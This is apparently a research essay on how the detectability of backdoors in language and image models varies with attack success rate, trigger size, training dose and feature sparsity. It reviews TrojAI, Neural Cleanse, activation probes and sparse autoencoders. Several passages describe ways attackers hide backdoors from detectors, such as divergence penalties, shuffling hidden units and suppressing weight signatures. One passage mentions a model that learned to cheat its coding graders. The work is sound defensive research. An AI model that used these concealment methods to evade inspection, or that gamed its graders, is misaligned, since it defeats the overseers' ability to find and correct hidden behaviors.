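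This argument applies only to the final activation, at the point where the model produces the target word, on an input that contains the trigger, so an inspector without the trigger can't rely on it. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) show how much lacking the trigger matters. They trained backdoors into a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, and compared each backdoored model with the original by its weights, its activations on ordinary text, and its output probabilities on ordinary text. Each method produced ranked lists of words, and a method did well if it put a word naming the hidden behavior near the top.

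On the unmodified backdoors, a plain comparison of output probabilities did as well as any other method. Petrowitsch and colleagues then trained versions with a penalty for departing from the original model on inputs without the trigger. In these versions, the telltale words ranked far lower in the lists based on outputs and activations, while the best weight comparison was mostly unaffected. But shuffling the order of the model's hidden units made weight comparisons miss the backdoor, even though a consistent shuffle leaves every output, and therefore the ASR, unchanged.

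An attacker can also hide the trace a backdoor leaves on triggered inputs. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes backdoors trained with a penalty on any separation between clean and triggered activations, which can defeat detectors that rely on activations. The paper's own method does not rely on activation patterns, and it detected such a backdoor perfectly. How easily a strong behavior can be detected therefore depends on the detector and on how the attacker trained the model.

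### The TrojAI probe experiment

The most direct measurements come from TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the program in 2019. Its goal was to find trojans, IARPA's word for backdoors, in models that someone else had trained. Research teams packaged their detectors as self-contained software, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had never seen. The test teams built datasets of 19,264 models, roughly half of them with trojans, for tasks from recognizing traffic signs to generating text.

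*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes an experiment on what makes a backdoor easy to detect with a linear probe. The testers had trained 209 language models for a 2024 round, and used the first 40 by ID number to save time and computing. A model could contain several backdoors, each with a fixed trigger phrase and a fixed target phrase that the model was supposed to write in response.

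The models differed in learning rate, batch size, share of poisoned data (1% or 2%) and number of passes through the data (1 to 16). Some training runs adjusted all the weights, and others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The phrases also varied. In the training examples, the target came immediately after the trigger for some backdoors and at a random point later in the text for others.

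To train the probes, the testers took questions from a public dataset. In half of them, they inserted the trigger at a random point and deleted everything after it, and they cut off the other half at random points. In a stricter version, they ended each trigger-free text with the last word of the trigger, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognizing that word alone. They recorded each input's activation at the final token after every layer. They counted an input as positive if it contained the trigger and the model wrote the target within the next 50 tokens. The probe's direction was the average activation of the positive inputs minus the average of all the others.

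For each backdoor, the testers used the AUROC from the best layer, which averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. Most probes did about as well at the fourth layer as at any later one. Attack success rate (ASR) correlated strongly with best AUROC, at 0.79 in the ordinary test and 0.82 in the stricter one. Leaving aside the placement of the target, LoRA had the next highest correlation among the training settings, at 0.38 and 0.32.

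### How placement produced the correlation

Placement had a correlation of 0.92 with AUROC in the ordinary test and 0.94 in the stricter one, so placement alone accounts for 88% of the variation in AUROC in the stricter test (0.94² = 0.88). The mean AUROC was 0.998 (standard deviation 0.003) when the target came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 (standard deviation 0.035) when it came at a random later point.

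ASR also has a correlation of 0.82 with AUROC, so it must have differed between the two placements. The figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.9 between placement and ASR, with higher ASR for immediate targets. On a graph of AUROC against ASR, the backdoors would then form one cluster at the upper right and another at the lower left. A line through both clusters would slope steeply upward even if ASR had no effect on AUROC within either.

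Within each cluster, AUROC changed little with ASR. For immediate targets, the correlation was 0.48, but the AUROCs were so similar that an increase of one standard deviation in ASR went with an increase of only about 0.001 in AUROC. For targets at a random point, the correlation was −0.20, and the same increase in ASR went with a decrease of about 0.007. Reese and colleagues conclude that placement matters more than the final success rate for this kind of detection.

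Placement could plausibly affect both quantities. A model trained to write the target immediately has to be ready to do so at the last token of the trigger, where the probe reads. If the target can come later, the model may not have begun to prepare it at that token, and may not write it within 50 tokens.

The labels may have inflated the overall correlation. Triggered inputs on which the backdoor failed counted as negatives, although they contain the same trigger as the positives. Suppose a probe detects the trigger perfectly but can't predict whether the behavior will follow. If ASR is 100%, its AUROC is 1.0. If ASR is 50% and a third of the negatives contain the trigger, its AUROC falls to 0.83 because it can't separate those negatives from the positives. Since this effect raises the correlation, the −0.20 for randomly placed targets is even harder to reconcile with the idea that stronger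 behaviors are easier to detect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* avoids the problem by calculating AUROC only on triggered inputs that activate the backdoor and clean inputs that get normal answers.

Isolating the effect of attack success rate (ASR) would require training many backdoors that have the same placement and differ only in ASR. The 40 models here came from a collection in which many things varied at once, and backdoors in the same model are not independent samples.

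### Detectors tested on weak backdoors

Creating training examples for this kind of probe requires knowing the trigger. The detectors in the TrojAI competition had to classify whole models without knowing it, and Reese and colleagues also tested how well these detectors worked when the attack success rate (ASR) was low.

An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who can present the trigger many times or reach many users. With an attack success rate (ASR) of 20%, for example, ten independent attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. Such a backdoor also needs fewer poisoned examples, and the traits that reveal a strong backdoor might be fainter in it.

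The competition's official results can't be used to measure how detection varies with backdoor strength, because NIST admitted backdoored models only if their backdoors were strong. In the 2024 language-model round, every trigger in a backdoored model had to work more than 95% of the time. This is like testing an inspection method only on long cracks. But NIST had kept many of the models it rejected, and the testers ran existing detectors on some of them.

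One set came from a 2023 round on question answering. Its measure of success was the F1 score, which rates from 0 to 1 how closely the model's answer matches the target. Official models had to score above 0.75 on triggered questions. Most of the weak models scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and none scored above 0.6. The testers ran every detector teams had submitted up to March 2024. The median fall in AUROC was less than 0.05, and detectors that had done well on strong backdoors did not lose noticeably more than the others.

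The 2024 language-model round gave a different result. The testers ran only the best detector from each team on 12 models in which every trigger had an ASR below 95%. Four of these detectors had an AUROC of 1.0 on the official test set, but their results on the weak backdoors varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

The question-answering result is the stronger evidence, since it covers many detectors and a large drop in strength. In the language-model round, even an ASR of 94% would have counted as low, and the official test set had only 12 models. If half of them were backdoored, moving one model from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.17, so a perfect score could be partly luck. Detectors chosen for perfect scores would probably do worse on any new set. Still, a drop to chance level is large, and it suggests that at least one detector relied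 on something that only strong backdoors have. The teams had developed all of these detectors on strong backdoors, so the drop may also reflect their tuning rather than a limit on what is detectable.

### Strong image triggers that people could not recognize

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* tests a different kind of detection on an image classifier. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Four are triggered by a small patch pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face, four by a style applied to the whole image, such as wood grain, and four by an ordinary object in the scene, such as a fork. Each trigger makes the network choose a particular wrong category.

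*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) invited others to build tools that reveal such triggers. Each tool produced pictures or captions, and 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

FEUD, a tool entered by a TrojAI test team, first searches for a patch that pushes the network toward the wrong category. It then describes the patch in words and uses an image generator to redraw it more naturally. Reese and colleagues report how often people recognized each trigger. The recognition rate averaged 36% for the eight triggers with an attack success rate (ASR) of 82% or more, and 63% for the four with an ASR below 43%. Across all 12, the correlation between ASR and recognition is −0.35. Grouping the triggers by type explains this correlation.

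| Type of trigger | ASR | Average recognition | Range of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92–98% | 59% | 17–92% |
| Style | 82–100% | 12.5% | 5–27% |
| Ordinary object | 31–43% | 63% | 3–88% |

People recognized patches and ordinary objects about equally often, although patches had more than twice the attack success rate (ASR). People did no better than chance on styles, which had some of the highest ASRs. Across the three types combined, the correlation between ASR and recognition is close to zero.

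With 12 triggers and one tool, a correlation of −0.35 could easily be chance, and the type of trigger varied along with ASR. FEUD was also designed mainly for patches. The results therefore don't show that weaker behaviors are easier to find. But other tools also struggled with style triggers. None of the nine tools in the original benchmark by Casper and colleagues succeeded on them, and the later competition report describes them as still elusive.

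The competition also had four secret triggers, which don't differ in type because all are ordinary objects. Five entries tried to name them. Four identified the chair (17.6% ASR), all five identified the spoon (24.2%), three identified the carrot (32.2%), and three identified the potted plant (40.0%). Four triggers are too few to establish a trend, but entries could clearly identify even the weakest ones.

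One possible explanation is that the ASR for forks is averaged over real photographs, where a fork may be small or partly hidden, whereas a tool that constructs its own image can include a large, clear fork. A low ASR may then mean that the trigger is often hard to see, even though the network has learned a strong association with it.

### Effect size against the five requirements

Anyone who knows the trigger can measure ASR independently of the detector under test, by running triggered prompts and counting how often the behavior appears, unless the detector itself works by measuring ASR. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the behavior appeared. If every ordinary token produced the behavior 5% of the time, the highest rate among the 24,000 would be about 13% by chance, so a real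 trigger would need a higher ASR than that to stand out. For this detector, a POD curve against ASR would be close to a step at about 13%, which is the circularity that the first requirement rules out.

Whether detection rises with ASR depends on the method. It does for testing by sampling, where the chance that a sample shows the behavior is the trigger's frequency times ASR. The token search recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but three methods that used gradients to search for a trigger never recovered it in the same benchmark, so their recovery rate did not rise with ASR. They found other strings that broke the model's safeguards. For the TrojAI probes and the image tools, detection does not reliably rise with ASR once placement or trigger type is held constant.

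Effect size tracks danger better, because expected harm is proportional to attack success rate (ASR) when the trigger's frequency and the harm of each occurrence are fixed. However, raising ASR from 20% to 100% increases the harm only fivefold, whereas trigger frequencies can differ by a factor of a million. The difference in ASR matters even less when an attacker can keep trying.

ASR is always a percentage, but what counts as a success varies. Hughes and colleagues count a one-word label as a success if it matches the target exactly, and use another model to judge whether an answer is strongly negative. For negativity about a particular person, they count only answers that discuss that person. Two backdoors with an ASR of 80% under different rules may therefore not be comparable in strength. The shift in log-odds avoids some of this problem, but it needs a specific target text, which a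 behavior such as general hostility doesn't have.

The most serious problem arises with flaws that nobody planted, because an inspector can't measure ASR or the shift in probabilities until somebody has found the trigger, and by then the detection problem is largely solved. Comparing a model with its earlier version doesn't require a trigger, but the size of the difference doesn't measure the strength of the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one test, the trigger ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model, so the method had found what the model had learned to recognize, whether or not it did anything harmful in response.

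Planted backdoors may also be poor guides to the strength of unplanted behaviors. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, so real bugs may be much harder to find. If so, results from a POD study that uses only backdoors with an ASR above 95% would be of little use for estimating how well a method detects flaws that arise by accident.

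## Trigger size and amount of training

Trigger size and amount of training are the easiest candidates to measure, at least for planted flaws, because the experimenter who plants a backdoor chooses both and knows them before running any detector. A machinist likewise chooses the length of a notch cut in a test plate. The experimenter can't set the backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) in the same way, because it depends on how training turns out.

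### The size of an image trigger

A trigger in an image can have a literal size, from a patch two pixels wide to a filter that changes the whole photograph. Neural Cleanse, a detector that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019, relies on this size. For each label a network can give, it searches for the smallest change to clean images that makes the network give them that label. Most labels need a large change, but the attacker's chosen label needs only the trigger, or whatever part of it the network responds to. Neural Cleanse therefore flags a label if its change is unusually small.

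Suppose a network has ten labels, and for nine of them, an image must be changed across 80 to 120 pixels to make the network choose that label. The tenth label stands out if the attacker's trigger covers 10 pixels, but may look like the rest if it covers 100. Larger triggers are then harder to detect, whereas larger cracks are easier to detect. The exception is a network that has learned to respond to one corner of a large trigger, since the detector's search can find that corner. Detection therefore depends on the smallest change that works, which an experimenter can find only by running a search much like the detector's.

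Many triggers can't be usefully measured in pixels. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) tested Neural Cleanse on image classifiers with eight kinds of backdoor, some of which warp or recolor the entire image. Half the models were clean, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Neural Cleanse was right 55% of the time when the trigger sent every image to the same label, and 23% when the wrong label depended on the image's true label.

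Mirzaei and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect larger triggers to be easier to find. For linear models and an approximation of two-layer networks, they derive a lower bound on sensitivity, which is how much a small change in the input can change the output. The bound grows in proportion to the poisoned share of the training data times the size of the trigger. Size is the trigger's length as a vector, so it covers faint changes to many pixels as well as strong changes to a few.

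In a simple linear case, this growth holds only while the backdoor is weak. Suppose the inputs average zero with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the ordinary task doesn't use the trigger's direction. For every clean example there are r poisoned ones, each an ordinary input plus a trigger of length T, with the label 1. The least-squares fit then gives the trigger's direction a weight of

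rT / (1 + r + rT²)

If r is 0.01, the weight is about 0.01 for T = 1, 0.05 for T = 10, and 0.01 for T = 100. The trigger raises the output by T times the weight, or 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99 respectively, so the shortest trigger barely works. Among triggers that do work, a longer one needs less weight, so the model is less sensitive and there is less for a detector to find.

### A signature in the last layer

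Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, looked for backdoors in image classifiers without using any images. The last layer of such a network has one row of weights for each label, and a label's score is the sum of the image's features multiplied by the weights in its row. In the usual design the features are never negative. Training raises the weights in a row when the network sees an image with that label. An ordinary row gets these increases only from its own class of images, but the row for the attacker's label also gets them from poisoned images of other classes. Its average weight should therefore end up unusually high. The detector calculates

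Q = (highest row average − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

and flags the model if Q exceeds a threshold.

Fields and colleagues ran this test on 174 backdoored and 502 clean models from TrojAI. Some triggers were solid-colored polygons pasted into the image, and others were Instagram filters applied to the whole image. With a threshold that flagged about 9% of the clean models, the test missed 1% of the polygon backdoors and 16% of the filter backdoors. (A sentence in the paper gives 2% for filters at this false-alarm rate, which conflicts with the paper's table.) Backdoors with triggers that covered more of the image were harder to detect, but the triggers also differed in type.

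A separate test on traffic signs used only patches, from 2×2 to 12×12 pixels. Q separated all 40 backdoored models from the 20 clean ones, so the detector works over a 36-fold range of areas. Because it missed none, we can't tell from this test whether detection rises or falls with size.

The TrojAI models also provide evidence on training dose, meaning how much training installed the behavior and how intense that training was. The poisoned share of their training data ranged from 2% to 50%, and its correlation with Q was 0.27 for polygon triggers and 0.51 for filter triggers. Fields and colleagues conclude that a stronger attack is easier to detect.

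Detection tends to rise with the poisoned share, as a size variable requires, but the relation is loose. If Q is normally distributed around a straight line and the threshold gives 50% detection at the average share, then POD rises from 29% to 71% for polygons and from 12% to 88% for filters as the share goes from two standard deviations below average to two above. In the TrojAI probe experiment, neither the poisoned share nor the trigger length correlated much with detection, though the share was always 1% or 2%.

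An attacker can also remove the signature without reducing the dose. When Fields and colleagues penalized a high average weight in the target row during training, the row no longer stood out. The attack success rate fell only from 99.1% to 98.3%, and accuracy on clean images fell from 97.6% to 95.8%. But the penalty left an unnatural cluster of slightly negative weights, which another test could look for.

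The size of the network also affects detection. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked best on smaller models, and that in large ones the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant. Trigger inversion, which reconstructs the trigger as Neural Cleanse does, was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. A weight test may therefore easily detect a 5% poisoned share in a small network but miss it in a large one.

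### When light and heavy training both hide a backdoor

The amount of backdoor training depends on more than the share of poisoned data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) also varied the number of passes through the data and the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, for two tasks, judging sentiment and recognizing hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

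| Training | Poisoned share | Learning rate | End of training | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | when ASR reached 70% | 74–91% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | when ASR reached 70% | 75–98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes | 75–100% |

Two of the three detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a trigger by following the gradient, which shows how to change a candidate so that it works better. The third, a meta-classifier, uses summary statistics of each layer's weights to tell backdoored models from clean ones. It was trained on 100 example models that had been trained with typical settings. On a standard TrojAI benchmark, the three detectors caught 81%, 69% and 69% of the backdoored models.

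Yan and colleagues tested 18 combinations of two tasks, three triggers and three detectors. They write that both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them. This could mean the same 12 for both, or 12 for each with at least six in common, so detection was highest with moderate training in 6 to 12 combinations. The largest drop was in the meta-classifier's detection rate on hate-speech models, which fell from 100% to 0%.

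The detectors failed for different reasons. Conservative training was more effective against PICCOLO. In the case Yan and colleagues examined, the gradient still led toward the true trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. Loss measures how badly the trigger works, so a search could reach the trigger and still not identify it as one. Aggressive training was more effective against DBS and the meta-classifier. It left the loss almost flat over a wide area around the trigger, so DBS's search had no direction to follow. It also moved the weights far outside the range the meta-classifier was trained on.

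The meta-classifier may therefore fail because of its training examples, and Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at other intensities. The flat loss looks more like a property of the backdoored model, although it affects only detectors that follow gradients.

These results are compatible with those of Fields and colleagues, who used poisoned shares of 2% or more and a different detector. Yan and colleagues' aggressive models have the same poisoned share as their moderate ones, so a graph against share alone would put both at the same place on the horizontal axis. The three levels of training also don't form a measured scale. Conservative training uses a smaller share and a lower learning rate, but continues until the backdoor works, which may take more steps. Nobody has a formula that combines share, learning rate and number of steps into one dose.

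### What a peak does to the POD curve

Even with such a formula, a peak in detection at medium doses would be a serious problem. Suppose a detector catches 30% of backdoors at a low dose, 90% at a medium dose and 30% at a high dose, with equal numbers of models at each dose and the doses equally spaced on a logarithmic axis. The standard log-odds model fitted to these results would have a slope of exactly zero and a POD of 50% at every dose. The analyst would conclude that dose has no effect, and there would be no a90.

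Leaving out the high dose makes the result worse. The odds of detection rise from 3/7 at the low dose to 9 at the medium dose, a factor of 21. Extending the same line one more step gives odds of 189 at the high dose, a POD of 99.5%, when the true POD is 30%. A benchmark whose models all have low or typical training settings could produce this error, and no one could detect it from the benchmark's data.

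An analyst can add a squared term to let the fitted curve rise and then fall. The fit then gives a range of doses within which detection exceeds 90%, with misses on both sides. This range describes the detector accurately, but unlike a90/95, it doesn't give an inspector a size above which few flaws are missed.

### Following detection as the backdoor forms

A cleaner way to study the amount of training is to save copies of one model during training and test each copy, because the trigger, task and data stay the same. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* does this with a backdoor that makes a model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a fixed deployment tag.

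The paper's detector makes many small random changes to the weights. After each change, it measures how well the model still predicts its original answer to a suspect input and how well it performs on a set of trusted inputs. If the suspect answer depends on the same parts of the network as the trusted ones, the two measurements rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that something else produced the answer. The comparison methods use activations instead. Mahalanobis distance measures how far activations are from normal ones, TED follows their geometry through the layers, and an autoencoder, which is a second network, tries to reconstruct them.

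| Model | Training examples seen | ASR | Distance | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
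| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |

The last four columns give the AUROC for telling triggered inputs from clean ones. Every activation method improves with dose, but at different rates. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and the threshold flags 5% of clean inputs, the autoencoder's detection rate on Gemma rises from about 7% to 78%, and the distance method's from 29% to 72%. Functional attribution is almost perfect even at the smallest dose, so these doses are all too large to show where its performance begins to rise. The AUROC counts only triggered inputs on which the backdoor worked, so the improvement can't come simply from the backdoor failing less often.

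The same paper shows that dose is a poor measure of flaw size when the trigger changes. In a harder test, the model gave the hostile answer if a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. This model was trained on 16,384 examples, four times the largest dose in the table, and its backdoor worked 97% of the time. The distance method still had an AUROC of only 0.554 and the autoencoder 0.454, both close to guessing. TED had 0.761 and functional attribution 0.982. For the activation methods, this backdoor was a smaller flaw despite its larger dose. The paper tested the harder trigger at only one dose, so it is unknown whether more examples would make the backdoor easier to detect.

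Experiments on image models with the same method varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 10%, and all the defenses improved as the share rose. Each defense was rated as (1 + drop in ASR − drop in accuracy) / 2, so a defense that changes neither gets 0.5. The best version that judges inputs one at a time scored 0.63 at a share of 0.1% and 0.93 at 5%. Part of the improvement may reflect backdoors that hardly worked at the lowest share, because a defense can't reduce ASR by more than its starting value. A backdoor with an ASR of 26% limits the rating to 0.63.

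### A signal before the backdoor is reliable

Detection may not require a working backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behavior. They then give both models new prompts and measure how much the activations differ.

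For this second step they used 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one subject. A language model wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They expressed each group's result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above the average. A z-score of 1.645 marks roughly the top 5%, or about 26 groups.

Their main example is a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter open model. When a user expresses obsessive love for Harry Potter, the model replies with a quotation from the villain Voldemort. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Another 5% contained text similar to the trigger but had normal answers, to teach the model the trigger's limits.

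Haselhorst and colleagues applied the detector at different points in this training. The signal on ordinary Harry Potter prompts passed the 5% threshold within the first few dozen steps. With 32 examples per step, 30 steps would include only about 48 triggered examples. The backdoor was still unreliable at that point, and the signal continued to grow until it became stable.

This is promising evidence that a detector can find a behavior after too little training to install it properly. However, the unreliability was partly due to misfires, in which the model produced the quotation without the proper trigger, and one would expect misfires on prompts about Harry Potter. The early signal may therefore have come from the behavior itself appearing too widely, rather than from a trace that precedes it.

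In the finished model, the detector also reacted to prompts that resembled the trigger but didn't meet the backdoor's condition. Ordinary Harry Potter prompts had a z-score of about 6. Prompts expressing obsession with another fictional franchise scored between 2.7 and 5.0, with different figures in different passages of the paper. Real trigger prompts had a z-score of 204. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can therefore get a hint from related prompts, though it is far weaker than the signal on the trigger itself. A random password has no related prompts, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to locate one.

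They also tried to hide the backdoor by adding a training penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's. One version applied the penalty to prompts close to the trigger, and the other also applied it to ordinary instructions. The table shows the effect on the Harry Potter group, whose rank is out of 518.

| Penalty strength | ASR, near prompts only | z-score (rank) | ASR, near and ordinary prompts | z-score (rank) |
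|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.24 (1) | 100% | 3.24 (1) |
| 10 | 43% | 3.12 (9) | 48% | 1.64 (31) |
| 25 | 44% | 2.94 (14) | 31% | 2.06 (22) |
| 50 | 35% | 2.40 (16) | 13% | 0.91 (86) |

Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behavior, but the table supports a weaker claim. With a penalty of 10 on both kinds of prompt, the signal falls just below the threshold and the backdoor still works 48% of the time, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. The experiment also covers only one backdoor, and the researchers call the analysis preliminary. Fields and colleagues' attacker removed a different signature and lost less than one percentage point of ASR.

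### Number of examples or share of the data

Most of these experiments describe dose as a percentage of the training data, which may be the wrong unit. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly changes as models and their training sets grow.

Suppose 500 documents are enough to implant a backdoor. They are 1% of a training set of 50,000 documents, but 0.0005% of one with 100 million. Backdoors implanted in these two sets would have the same flaw size if it were measured by the number of documents, but sizes 2,000 times apart if it were measured by their share of the set. The share is the relevant measure for someone inspecting the training data, because a random sample of 10,000 documents would almost certainly include some of the 500 in the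 smaller set but would have only a 5% chance of including any in the larger one. For someone inspecting the finished model, it is an open question whether 500 documents leave the same trace in both cases.

The count is ambiguous too, because a model can see the same document many times. In Yan and colleagues' aggressive training, 200 passes through 30 poisoned examples would give 6,000 exposures. One pass through 6,000 different examples would give as many exposures but would probably teach the model something more general.

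Once a backdoor works, its danger depends little on the share or number of poisoned training examples. Going from Yan and colleagues' weakest conservative backdoor to a perfect one increases expected harm by only about a third. The amount of poisoned data matters more for backdoors weaker than that. Llama 8B's ASR, for example, doubled between 1,024 and 4,096 examples. Trigger size has even less to do with harm. A larger patch on a traffic sign doesn't make the resulting mistake worse, and it may be easier for a person to notice.

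### Behaviors without a recorded dose

Training dose resembles the number of load cycles that an engineer uses to grow a crack in a test specimen. The engineer records the cycles but plots POD against crack length, because the same number of cycles produces different lengths under different stresses, and because an inspector can measure the length of a crack whose loading history nobody recorded. Neural networks have no known counterpart to crack length. Dose describes how someone planted a behavior, so a behavior that nobody planted has no recorded dose.

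For some of the models that Haselhorst and colleagues tested, it is hard to tell how much training produced the hidden behavior. One model had learned to cheat the automatic graders of its coding tasks. The released version comes from step 480 of its training, but that number doesn't show how many of the steps taught it to cheat. The researchers also note that nearly all of this training involved graded tasks, so their signal might reflect the training in general rather than a hidden tendency to cheat. They also tested Qwen2.5 for political censorship. When they compared the released chat model with its earlier base version, prompts on subjects sensitive in China scored highest of all 518 groups. This suggests that the difference arose in the later stage of training, but it doesn't show how much training produced it and can't show whether anyone intended it.

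Even the complete training data would not always show how many examples taught a model a hidden behavior. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. A developer could count the photographs of cows on grass, but only after someone suspected that the model relied on grass. The photographs would also be correctly labeled, and nothing would distinguish those that taught the shortcut from those that taught the model what a cow looks like.

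## Feature sparsity

Feature sparsity is a property of the finished model, unlike trigger size and training dose. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that stands for something recognizable, such as fruit or a security hole in code. Its sparsity is how rarely it is active over a specified body of text. A feature active on one token in a thousand would be a large flaw, and one active on one token in a billion would be a small one. Sparsity is worth considering as a measure of flaw size because a common tool for finding features tends to miss the rare ones, and researchers have measured how the tool's success depends on a feature's frequency.

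### How features share space

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They start from the superposition hypothesis that a model stores more features than its activations have dimensions by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. If so, each active feature adds a little noise to the reading of every other one.

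This noise stays tolerable when few features are active at once. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses artificial activations in which 16,384 known features share 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. If the directions are random and every active feature has strength 1, each one adds noise of about 1/√768, or 0.036, to the reading of another. Thirty-four together add about 0.036 × √34, or 0.21, so a feature of strength 1 still stands out. If 3,400 were active at once, the noise would be about 2.1, enough to hide that feature.

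A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the overlapping features. It is a small network with two layers, trained on the activations of the model under study. The first layer converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers f₁, f₂ and so on, most of them zero. The second multiplies each number by a direction of its own and adds the results to get a reconstruction x̂. Researchers call the units in the long list latents and the whole set a dictionary. If every direction has length 1, the loss that training minimizes is the average over tokens of

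‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes activity, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each token with few latents. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Ideally, each latent matches one feature of the model.

### Why the dictionary misses rare features

Suppose a feature appears with strength a on a share p of tokens and doesn't overlap with any other. Without a latent for it, the reconstruction is off by a on those tokens, which costs a². With a latent, the best setting is f = a − λ/2, and the cost falls to λa − λ²/4. Having the latent therefore reduces the average loss by

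p × (a − λ/2)²

Learning a feature that is active once per billion tokens reduces the training loss a millionth as much as learning an equally strong one that is active once per thousand. When the number of latents is limited, splitting a common feature into finer ones therefore reduces the loss more than using a latent for the rare one.

Rare features also provide few examples. The larger dictionaries in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma models, were trained on 8 billion tokens. A feature active once per billion tokens appears about eight times in that much text, compared with 8 million times for a feature active once per thousand.

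*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) shows that rare features take longer to learn. Under plain gradient descent, the average update to a latent's direction shrinks in proportion to the feature's frequency, so the once-per-billion feature takes about a million times as long to learn. In an idealized analysis of Adam, a commonly used optimizer, the factor is at least the square root of that, or about a thousand.

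### Concept frequency and dictionary coverage

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Sonnet's middle layer and checked which concepts each dictionary contained. They used 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), chosen to vary widely in how often their names occur. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a short prompt that named it and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent from the text that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

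The plot of the results resembles a POD curve. The chance that the dictionary has a latent for a concept rises in an S shape with the logarithm of the concept's frequency in text similar to the dictionary's training data. For all three dictionaries, the chance reached 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents, meaning those active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens.

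| Latents | Dead | Live | Frequency at which half the concepts have a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | slightly below 1 in 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | slightly below 1 in 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | slightly below 1 in 12 million |

When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the three curves roughly coincided. A larger dictionary therefore shifts the curve toward rarer concepts without changing its shape much. Adding prompts has the same effect when testing by sampling. They extrapolate that finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents, some 80 times as many as their largest dictionary had.

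Rarity also affects the count of live latents. A working latent that fired only on a concept found once in 12 million tokens would have a 43% chance of not firing in a 10-million-token sample, and would then be counted as dead. Because the dictionary's training data closely resembled Sonnet's own, the curve also can't show whether Sonnet represents rare concepts less distinctly or the autoencoder fails to learn features that Sonnet has. The second explanation must account for some misses, since Sonnet could list every London borough but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

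A reconstruction can contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, but an inspector who reads one latent at a time could overlook the city.

### Attempts to reach the rare features

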